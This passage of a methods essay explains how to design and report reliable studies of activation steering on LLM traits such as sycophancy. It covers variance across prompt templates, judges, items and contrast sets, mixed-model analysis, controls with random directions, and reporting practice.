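Some of these errors should be smaller in a steering study, because subtracting the unsteered score would remove most of the judge term and the interaction between wordings and judges. Judges' disagreements about particular replies would remain, because the steered and unsteered replies are different texts.

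### One faulty prompt on MMLU

Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to three models, using four test templates, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The study needed no judge because MMLU's multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the mean, and the three terms that involve prompts made up 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four templates. In a version of the analysis designed for right-or-wrong scores, the prompt terms made up 6.1%.

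Again, templates would account for a larger share of the error variance in a study that used only one. All three prompt terms are divided by the number of templates, so using one template instead of four would make them four times as large, or about 10% of the new total. If the researcher then used ten times as many questions from the same categories, the share could reach about a third, because the error from the choice of questions would shrink and not because the templates had more influence.

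Messing also wrote a fifth template, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off for length before the models gave an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. If the other terms stayed the same, that one template would have made the prompt terms about 84 times as large. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so one extreme template can outweigh several that agree.

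Messing excluded the fifth template because admissible templates must keep the answer format constant. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the models know, since a cut-off response is little evidence of that. The 70% still fairly describes what someone would find if they used all five templates with the same length limit and scoring rule.

The set of templates can also be defined much more broadly. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, and treated each harness (the system prompt, tools and control loop around a model) as a prompt variant. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they overlap for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between six harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

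### Why more items can make an interval less accurate

Messing tested confidence intervals on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Three judges scored every match under five wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording was treated as the right value. An ordinary 95% interval from a single combination worked reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches it contained the right value only 78% of the time.

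A simple model reproduces this decline. Suppose that single results have a standard deviation of *s*, and that the long-run averages of different configurations have a standard deviation of τ around the right value. With *n* items, the usual interval extends 1.96*s*/√*n* either side of the estimate. But the estimate's typical distance from the right value is √(τ² + *s*²/*n*), which never falls below τ. If both kinds of error are normally distributed, then:

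coverage = P(|*Z*| < 1.96 / √(1 + *n*τ²/*s*²))

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable. With *s* at 49 percentage points, which is typical for a score of 0 or 1, and τ at only 1.4 points, the results are:

| Items | Interval extends either side by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 94% |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 17% |

A 1.4-point difference between configurations hardly matters in the first row, where the interval is wide, but it accounts for almost all the error in the last row.

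Messing's intervals, which include the variation between judges and wordings, had coverage of at least 95% throughout. Averaging over the configurations also raised the scores' agreement with human voters, from 67.0% to 72.5% for ratings from 1 to 5 and from 68.3% to 69.6% for direct comparisons of two answers.

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the configuration without looking at the results. If someone tries *K* configurations and reports only the best, the expected overstatement of the average effect is the standard deviation between configurations times the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. For example, if a steering team tries five test templates and the standard deviation of their effects is 10 points, the expected maximum is 1.16 and the expected overstatement is about 11.6 points.

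### Prompts as a facet in ratings of lessons

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, ran a fully crossed study with prompts as one of its facets. They had 16 language models read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rate aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. Each model used three prompts: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra detail from the rubric. Hardy and Kim then compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and decomposed the squared differences. These are some of the components:

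| Source | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2% | 0–58% |
| Models | 7% | 2–18% |
| Models × prompts | 2% | 0–4% |
| Models × prompts × transcripts | 14% | 4–17% |
| Models × aspects × transcripts | 19% | 5–23% |
| Remainder | 24% | 6–29% |

The study concludes that changing the prompt or the model is unlikely to bring the ratings reliably closer to what pupils learn. Its estimates suggest that no prompt was much better than the others on average, but with only three prompts, the interval for the prompt component is too wide to rule out a large effect.

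The 14% is the more secure finding. A prompt could noticeably change one model's error on one lesson, though these changes mostly averaged out over lessons. Differences were similarly small on average but larger for particular combinations in Messing's safety ratings and Braun's comparison of extraction templates.

Hardy and Kim decomposed errors rather than ratings, so their variance shares aren't directly comparable with Messing's. Their prompts also differ in more than wording. One asks for step-by-step reasoning, and Messing's rule for admissible templates would exclude it.

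### The case for large effects

The best-known evidence that templates matter comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 percentage points between two formats with the same meaning.

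That figure is an extreme. Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is about three standard deviations, so 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. By the same conversion, Messing's four MMLU templates had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

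Sclar and colleagues also found an interaction between models and formats, in that a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format reversed their order, again by at least 2 points, about 14% of the time.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that left the correct answers unchanged. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type:

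| Model | Typos, spacing and dropped words | Padding with extra characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to follow. Typos and padding did much more harm. Each word had a 50% chance of a typo, and the padding added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the text. These changes fairly test whether a model copes with messy input, but few steering researchers would accept a prompt full of typos as an equally good test template.

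One of the additions was a persona, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 28.7% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1 point. A persona prompt can therefore lower a weak model's accuracy as well as change its manner.

### Half of which variance?

Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models to the changes in the prompt, and over a quarter in the commercial models. Their decomposition starts from single answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong:

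total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The last term covers every way a model can get a question right under one version of the prompt and wrong under another. It therefore includes general differences between versions, interactions between versions and questions, and random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they describe the prompt share as an upper bound.

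Half of this variance can come from prompts even if accuracy barely changes between them. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly under every version of the prompt, and each of the other 200 correctly under half of the versions. Average accuracy is 90%, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The variance within each of the 200 unstable questions is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all 1,000 questions. The prompt share is therefore 0.05/0.09, or 56%. But if the model's correctness on each unstable question varies independently, the standard deviation of accuracy between versions is only 0.7 percentage points.

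Romanou and colleagues report about half and Messing reports 2.7%, in large part because Messing's figure is for the mean score, where interactions between prompts and questions largely cancel. The figure for single answers matters more to someone who needs to rely on a particular answer.

The measured effect of a template also depends on which model output is scored. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that templates typically affect a model's logits more than the questions do. A template can change the logits considerably without changing which answer has the highest one, so templates can account for much of the variance in logits but little of the variance in accuracy. Steering studies that score the gap between two logits, such as those by Braun and by Tan and colleagues, could therefore detect template effects that a count of the chosen answers would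 miss.

### Scoring as the cause

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt templates comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. They scored the models with the usual methods, which compare the probabilities of the answer options or extract an answer by fixed rules. They then used a language model to check whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

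On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates, so the range was probably 1.7 points.)

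Agreement between model rankings improved less uniformly. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from .30 to .92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from .15 to .50 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA correlation reaches .90 when all seven models are included. As in the judge studies, a wide range of ability makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rankings were about as stable with rule-based scoring as with the judge (.96 in both cases). The rules there simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the right answer. The problem seems to come from rules that reject correct answers because of their form, as would also have happened with Messing's fifth template.

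Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all wrong. The team measured agreement between templates with Fleiss' kappa, which was between .67 and .79 for the individual benchmarks. For right-or-wrong scores under 12 templates, kappa converts directly into the share of variance within questions:

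share within questions = (1 − kappa) × 11/12

This gives 19% to 30%. Romanou and colleagues put the same quantity at about half for open-weight models and over a quarter for commercial ones. The comparison is loose because each of Hua and colleagues' figures comes from one model and only 50 questions, and their templates contained no deliberate typos. Still, the two sets of results, which seem to support opposite conclusions, differ by a factor of about two or less on this measure. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but a fair number of individual answers still changed with the template.

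### Underspecified prompts as the cause

A different explanation for prompt sensitivity is that many tests don't tell the model clearly enough what to do. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and list the possible answers. They wrote or collected ten variants of each kind for seven datasets, and tested five models with and without instruction tuning.

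On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 2–3% on average across the instruction prompts and by 20–30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions, so their main benefit was making performance more consistent across prompts.

A possible reason is that the valid answers were very unlikely after a minimal prompt, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. The model put almost all its probability on other text, but the scoring rule still picked the most probable valid answer. The ranking of such unlikely answers can easily change with the prompt's wording.

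Pecher and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the models' internal activations. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate after minimal prompts. Minimal prompts therefore affect how a model processes the question, so a better rule for reading its output would not fully correct for their effect.

Missing instructions don't fully explain why results vary between prompts. On a set of news articles, every model did worse with the instruction prompts, and in several cases the results also varied more. Adding two worked examples for each answer helped more consistently than instructions alone. But Sclar and colleagues' prompts already contained both instructions and examples, and their median gap was still 7.5 points.

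*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variants, found that prompts that performed well also gave less variable results. Precise terms and explicit instructions were associated with this stability. Part of the relationship between performance and variability may be arithmetic, because a right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.25 when accuracy is 50% but only about 0.05 when it is 95%.

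### How far the explanations apply to traits

Both explanations fit personality questionnaires fairly well, because these require fixed answers and researchers often read the answers from the model's probabilities. Pecher and colleagues' results are a reason to check how much total probability the model gives to the valid answers. That total was only about 4% in the balloon game that Kocielnik and colleagues used to measure risk-taking, so the wording of that test could affect its results for reasons unrelated to risk.

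Rigid matching can't explain template effects on free-text trait scores, because a judge already scores those answers. Hua and colleagues' remedy of using a judge is also harder to apply to traits. Their judge could compare each response with a correct answer and ignore differences in style, whereas a trait judge has no correct answer to use and often has to score style itself. For example, a steered model might write "What a wonderful idea" under one template and "That could work" under another. The two replies might count as the same answer to a factual question, but they should receive different scores for sycophancy.

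Some scoring faults can still affect free text. If a template leads to long answers, a length limit may cut them off, and researchers could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in the trait.

Underspecification is a more plausible cause of variation in free-text tests, but removing it may defeat the tests' purpose. A question about sycophancy has to leave the model free to flatter or disagree. Instructions on how to respond would probably make the answers more uniform, partly by suppressing the behaviour the researcher wants to observe. In the judge's instructions, however, a clear rubric and a well-explained scale can reduce error without influencing the steered model.

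A template's share of the variance therefore depends on which templates the researcher includes and how they score the answers. Messing's four MMLU templates were close equivalents, scored against an answer key, and hardly changed the mean. The three formats in the OLMo-3 experiment differed far more and accounted for about 93% of the variance between cells. For close paraphrases that test a steered trait with the same questions and rubric, the share could fall anywhere between these results.

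## A design whose result would hold under other reasonable choices

Published estimates of the template's share range from under 1% to over 90%, so a researcher who steers a new trait can't rely on an existing figure. They can instead measure the share in a small pilot study, then use the result to decide how many templates, contrast sets, items and judges the full study needs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers part of this work in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), which explains how evaluators can base their error estimates on an explicit statistical model. According to NIST's summary of the document, *New Report*, an accuracy score can describe either the particular questions in a benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. A claim about the wider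 population needs a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on that population.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their accuracy varied more across the table questions. The split in NIST's summary covers only questions and repeated trials, but a researcher can extend the same kind of model to templates by adding a term for them.

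### Stating the claim

The first step is to decide what the study will claim. A study needs only a mean effect with a standard error to support a claim about one trait, but to rank traits it needs enough of them to estimate how much they differ.

The researcher then decides which facets to average over. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) proposes averaging over a facet if the reported result doesn't name the condition and any other condition could replace it. If the result names the condition, as in "sycophancy in dialogues", the paper proposes reporting each condition separately. By this rule, a steering study would average over phrasings of "answer briefly" but report chat and agent settings separately.

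Averaging over the wrong facet can hide a reversal. On a set of science questions, Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama 3.2 3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. They found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend separating settings when in doubt, because separating two that agree reduces statistical power only somewhat. They also choose which settings to average over before the analysis, so that nobody can hide an inconvenient difference by averaging.

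### Checking that templates are equivalent

The next step is to write out every extraction, test and judge template in full and have somebody check that they ask for the same thing. A program can do some of the checking. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, test whether judges keep their verdicts when the instruction changes its wording, and their program checks four properties of each pair of templates:

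- Both templates allow the same set of answers.
- No answer means opposite things in the two templates.
- Each template uses the vocabulary of its own task.
- The two templates are not near-duplicates.

They had good reason to check the second property. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look more sensitive to wording than it was. A steering study would have an equivalent fault if a rubric used 100 to mean "not at all sycophantic".

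A program can't tell whether two instructions call for the same judgement. Paired templates in *JudgeSense* differ in reading difficulty by up to 3.7 US school grades, which might make one of them harder to follow. Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have independent raters check their pairs, but in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether both prompts in each pair required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the annotators largely agreed (a kappa of .78). Some pairs could still be doubtful despite that average, so a researcher should check the rating for each pair and replace templates in the lowest-rated pairs.

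Most steering papers make claims about a trait without naming a wording, so their claims cover paraphrases whether or not the researchers tested any. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies only typos, line breaks and single synonyms, and treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation. This makes sense for a company that will always use one prompt and says so, but not for a general claim about a trait.

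Templates have to be checked for faults before anyone sees the steering effects, because a researcher who has seen them may be tempted to find fault only with templates that gave weak results. It also helps to run each template on a few questions and look for refusals and cut-off answers, since a single faulty template can dominate the variance, as one did in Messing's MMLU study.

### Fixing the steering strength

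The researcher also needs to choose the layer and the strength α before the pilot, using questions that won't be used again. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four open models. For sycophancy, Raj derived the vector from 900 examples, chose the layer and strength on another 300, and tested the choice on a final 300. Raj chose the combination with the strongest effect among those that kept the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a fixed limit, and changed nothing afterwards.

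The behavioural effects ranked similarly on the selection questions and the final ones, with a rank correlation of .945. The limits on damage held less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3 points. Choosing a strength on very few questions is riskier still. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests each candidate strength on five questions and keeps the one with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. Testing on five other questions might well lead to a different choice.

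The same α can also mean different things for different vectors, because contrast sets produce vectors of different lengths. Raj therefore reports the strength relative to the model's normal activations:

relative strength = |α| × (length of the vector) / (typical length of the activations)

If α is 3, the vector has a length of 2 and activations have a typical length of 60, the relative strength is 3 × 2 / 60 = 0.1. Matching relative strength doesn't guarantee equal side effects, though. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered Llama 8B towards each of two opposed values with the same α, and coherence was 91.0 for one value and 28.5 for the other.

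Another option is to compare vectors at equal coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the strength at which each method's answers reach a target coherence, and compares the trait scores there. This is fairer for testing which vector changes the trait more for the same loss of coherence. Equal relative strength is more suitable for testing how much the choice of contrast pairs matters with everything else held constant. In either case, repeating part of the study at a lower and a higher strength would show whether the conclusion depends on strength, as it did in Pinto's comparison of chat and agents.

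### Running a crossed pilot

A pilot that crosses all the facets could use six test templates, three contrast sets, eight items, three judges and two answers per combination. This takes 288 steered answers, 288 unsteered answers and 1,728 judge calls to score them all. With two answers per combination, the analysis can separate the most complex interaction from random variation between answers.

The closest published example is a study of reading from activations, not steering. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method for detecting test awareness in a model. As when building a steering vector, researchers subtract the mean activations for ordinary-looking prompts from those for prompts that announce a test. They then score how well the resulting direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël kept the task text identical and wrote six wordings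 for each kind of prompt. Pairing every wording of one kind with every wording of the other gave 36 directions per model.

Across four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one pair of wordings and one block of items, the generalizability coefficient for ranking the models was .018. It would rise to .541 with unlimited wordings, but only to .021 with unlimited items. The correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −.99 to +.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher who used a single pair of wordings could have reported that scores rise with size or that they fall.

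Noël's analysis also shows that treating contrast pairs as independent templates can inflate a coefficient when the pairs share wordings. The coefficient for the full design is .629 if the 36 pairs are treated as unrelated, but it falls to .257 when the analysis accounts for there being only six wordings on each side. A steering team that combines five flattering prompts with five candid ones should likewise give each side its own term in the statistical model rather than count 25 independent contrast sets.

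The number of wordings needed is much less certain. Noël estimates that about nine would bring the coefficient to .80 if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and measures a requirement of ten in another model family, OLMo-2. When the two sides are analyzed separately, the estimate for the test-announcing side is 56. These estimates rest on four models per family, and across three families the coefficient for a single pair ranged from .012 to .263. They also apply to ranking models by a detection score, so a steering study needs its own pilot.

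### Fitting a mixed model

For a study of one trait, each row of the data can hold one judge's score for a steered answer minus the same judge's score for an unsteered answer to the same item under the same template. In the R package lme4, which Kishore also uses, the model might be:

```r
fit <- lmer(
  effect ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | contrast) + (1 | item) + (1 | judge) +
    (1 | template:item) + (1 | template:contrast) + (1 | template:judge) +
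    (1 | answer),
  data = pilot, REML = TRUE
)
```

The `1` after the tilde is the average steering effect. Each term in brackets adds a variance component, so `(1 | template)` estimates how much the effect varies between templates, and `(1 | template:item)` estimates how much the differences between templates depend on the item. The `answer` label identifies each steered answer and its unsteered partner, so that the program doesn't treat three judges' scores for the same answer as three separate answers. The leftover variance is then mostly judges' disagreement about single answers. A study of several traits would add terms for the trait and its interactions, and would give every item and contrast set its own label.

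The setting `REML` stands for restricted maximum likelihood, an estimation method that handles missing scores. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001. However, scores missing because of refusals are rarely missing at random. If a model refuses mainly under one template, the remaining answers under that template may be misleading, so the researcher should report the refusal rate for each template.

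A variance estimated from a handful of templates is very imprecise. If four templates give an estimate of 40 and their effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 560, even with no other noise. With ten templates and the same estimate, it runs from 19 to 133. Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings, which is feasible because wordings take little effort to write.

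*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports simulations in which three phrasings of a judge's instruction recovered the right variance component on average across 200 simulated studies. The estimate from any single study could still be far from that average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives a real example of this uncertainty. With only five models and four benchmarks, its generalizability coefficient was .251, with an interval from .000 to .879, so the data are consistent with both a useless measurement and a very good one.

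When a judge panel is small, researchers can treat the judges as fixed and restrict the claim to that panel. In Kishore's simulated data, this raises the coefficient for four templates and three judges from .93 to .98.

**Negative estimates and chance results.** Some variance component estimates will be negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets these to zero but reports which ones they were, because a negative estimate means the design couldn't separate the facet's effect from noise. The facet may still have an effect. The study also runs its analysis on synthetic data in which the choice of instrument makes no difference. A steering researcher could do the same with simulated scores that have no template effect. If the analysis still attributes 10% of the variance to templates, an estimate of 10% from real data is little evidence of a template effect.

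Ratings often pile up at 0 and 100, the ends of the scale. If strong steering gives average scores of 98, 99 and 99 under three templates, the templates will look interchangeable, but they might differ greatly at a lower strength. Kishore advises reporting the distribution of scores and checking the result with an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the ratings. Better still, the researcher can choose items and a steering strength that keep most scores away from both ends.

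### Comparing designs in an invented example

Suppose that a pilot on sycophancy produces these components, in squared points on a 0–100 scale:

| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Test templates | 40 |
| Contrast sets | 10 |
| Items | 200 |
| Judges | 30 |
| Templates × items | 60 |
| Residual, per generated answer | 300 |

To keep the example short, the other interactions are zero and the residual covers a steered answer together with its unsteered partner. Items and answers have by far the largest components, so it would be natural to spend the budget on them. A typical study might use one template, one contrast set and one judge, with 20 items and ten answers to each. Dividing each component by the number of conditions gives:

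SE² = 40/1 + 10/1 + 200/20 + 30/1 + 60/20 + 300/200 = 94.5

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 9.7 points. A researcher who looked only at the spread between items would see just the parts that vary between them:

200/20 + 60/20 + 300/200 = 14.5

This implies a standard error of 3.8 points. If the measured effect were 30 points, the interval based on items would run from 23 to 37, and the interval covering all the sources from 11 to 49.

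Here are four possible designs, counting both steered and unsteered answers:

| Templates | Contrast sets | Items | Judges | Answers per combination | Generated answers | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 400 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 400 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 800 | 2,400 | 5.6 |

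Using ten times as many items requires ten times as many generated answers and judge calls, and reduces the standard error by only 0.7 points. The third design uses as many judge calls as the first and half as many generated answers, yet its standard error is almost a third smaller. The only extra work is writing four templates and choosing a second judge.

The last design can be run with far fewer answers and judge calls. It pairs every steered answer with its own unsteered one, but unsteered answers don't depend on the contrast set, so the researcher can reuse them across the four vectors. This reduces the total to 500 answers and 1,500 judge calls. If steered and unsteered answers each contribute half the residual, the standard error rises only from 5.6 to 5.7. The researcher could also rotate the contrast sets, so that each pairing of template and item uses just one of the four vectors.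 That takes 200 answers and 600 judge calls, for a standard error of 5.8. Rotation makes some interactions harder to estimate, which is a good reason to run every combination in the pilot, but not necessarily in the main study.

These projections depend on the pilot's uncertain estimates. If the template component were 13, the first design would have a standard error of 8.2 and the last one 5.1. If it were 560, the standard errors would be 24.8 and 11.7. The precision is hard to predict, but the last design is more precise in both cases. Messing's simulations support relying on such rankings, because in the standard scenario the most useful change to the design could be identified from the projections every time.

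The design should also vary the judge's prompt template, which requires no new answers from the steered model. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues had each judge score an item twice with the same instruction and again with a reworded one. Across their readable results from 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points more than repetition did when judges chose between two answers, and by 18 points more when they rated coherence from 1 to 5. Trait judges also rate on a scale, so the wording of their instructions might matter about as much.

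### Running the study with controls

The full study should also steer with random directions, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, to show how much the score moves when a vector has nothing to do with the trait. Testing eight random directions with five templates and 20 items adds 800 answers, and having three judges score each answer adds 2,400 judge calls. This doubles the size of the design with five templates and four contrast sets, so a researcher might rotate the random directions as well.

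Making the random directions as long as the steering vector isn't enough for a fair comparison. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that two equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. They instead match directions by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

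Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the next token *x* without steering, and *q*(*x*) is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if steering doesn't change these probabilities, and it grows as they become more different.

On Qwen3 14B, an anti-sycophancy vector moved the score by 4.23, and none of 320 matched random directions moved it as far. Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control that randomly swapped which text in each contrast pair counted as positive. Four of 320 such vectors beat the real one, so the real vector failed the test they had set in advance. However, a quarter of the swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Those four may have worked because they partly matched the real vector. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely the control vectors resemble the real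 one, as well as whether the real one beats them.

Comparing with random directions tests whether an effect is specific, but not whether the answers remain usable. Researchers usually have a judge rate coherence to check this. Sun and Zhang's instruction to the judge allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it makes sense as a reply. This keeps coherence separate from the trait, but a steered model could lose much of its knowledge without losing coherence. Raj found that settings that passed three accuracy tests could still damage abilities those tests didn't cover. A study should therefore include a short test of whatever ability matters for its claim. It should also report coherence for each template, since an average of 60 could come from 90 under one and 30 under another.

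### Why the best template inflates the result

Researchers often try several templates while developing a study and keep the one that works best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, with their scores under a range of plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median for those prompts. Developers could produce this pattern without meaning to mislead anyone, by publishing the score from their best prompt.

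A prompt can score best among many by chance alone. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments improved a score by 0.019. If all 36 had been equally good, the best one would still have appeared to improve the score by 0.027 on average through luck.

The usual way to avoid an inflated score is to make the choice using some of the data and report the result on the rest. In a simulation of leaderboards, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that splitting the data removes almost all of the inflation in the winner's score, leaving an average bias of 0.06 percentage points. The corrected scores still vary, so their typical error is 1.64 points, compared with 1.97 without correction and 1.55 with the best resampling method.

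Splitting the items doesn't fully solve the problem for steering. In the invented example, suppose a team tries five templates with 20 items and ten answers each, and reports the largest effect. On average, that effect will exceed the mean across admissible templates by about 7.8 points. Only 0.8 points of this comes from lucky items and answers, which new items would correct. The other 7.0 points are real for the chosen template, but somebody using another template would not get them.

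The effect to report depends on the claim. If the steered model will always run under the chosen template, the paper should name that template and report the steering effect under it on new items. If the claim is about the trait in general, the paper should report the mean effect over all the templates, including those where the effect was weak.

### When a repeatable score measures the wrong thing

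These steps improve reliability, which is how well a result would repeat under other acceptable conditions, but they don't establish validity, which is whether the score measures the intended trait. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) builds steering vectors from questions with coded answers, then tests them with the original code and with the code reversed. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original code and zero with the code reversed. The effect with the original code stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 with five different random controls, so a researcher who used only that code would have had a precise and repeatable result that depended heavily on how the answers were labelled.

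Even a valid measure can mislead if readers take it for a measure of something else. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from trait descriptions changed what models said about risk but not what they did. They then combined one vector that moved self-reports with another that moved behaviour in the opposite direction. The models' reported and actual risk-taking went opposite ways in 69% to 89% of combinations. A model could therefore score as cautious on a questionnaire very consistently while still taking risks.

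Adding more templates or judges wouldn't reveal either fault, so the study needs at least one test that could prove the interpretation wrong. For a sycophancy vector, this might be a set of questions with reversed answer labels, or a task in which the model has to correct a user's mistake. The researcher can also check whether the effect remains after controlling for answer length, because Kishore's simulated judges rewarded length and the reliability figures didn't reveal it.

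Researchers can also check an automatic judge against human ratings of some of the answers, which may show that the judge is unreliable. When Luo and colleagues compared one such judge with three human raters, it scored only .562 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect. They treated the results that depended on this judge as descriptive only.

### What to report

Other researchers need enough information to judge the result and to plan their own studies. A paper should include:

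- **The claim:** the object of measurement, and which facets the researcher treated as random or fixed.
- **The texts:** every extraction, test and judge template, with the results of the equivalence check and any templates that failed it.
- **The settings:** the layer, the strength and how the researcher chose them, plus model versions, access dates and sampling temperature.
- **The design:** the number of conditions for each facet, which combinations the study ran, and the rates of refusals and unusable answers.
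- **The results:** the mean effect with its interval, the effect under each template, and all the variance components with intervals.
- **The checks:** results for random directions, coherence, abilities and human ratings.

It is important to report the effect under each template. Noël recommends publishing the score for every wording, because a summary hides the variation that readers most need to see. Results also depend on how the method is coded. Noël tried 12 implementations of the same published method, which differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. All 12 fitted the published description, yet the choice between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

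Coefficients also need intervals, which researchers often omit. Hardy and Kim obtain them with a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible sets of variance components. They calculate the coefficient for each set and use the spread of the results as the interval.

In the invented example, the design with five templates and four contrast sets might lead to this summary: "Steering raised sycophancy by 30 points (95% interval 18 to 42) across comparable templates, contrast sets, questions and judges. The five templates' average effects ranged from 22 to 37 points." The interval extends slightly more than 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate because the study has only a few templates and judges.
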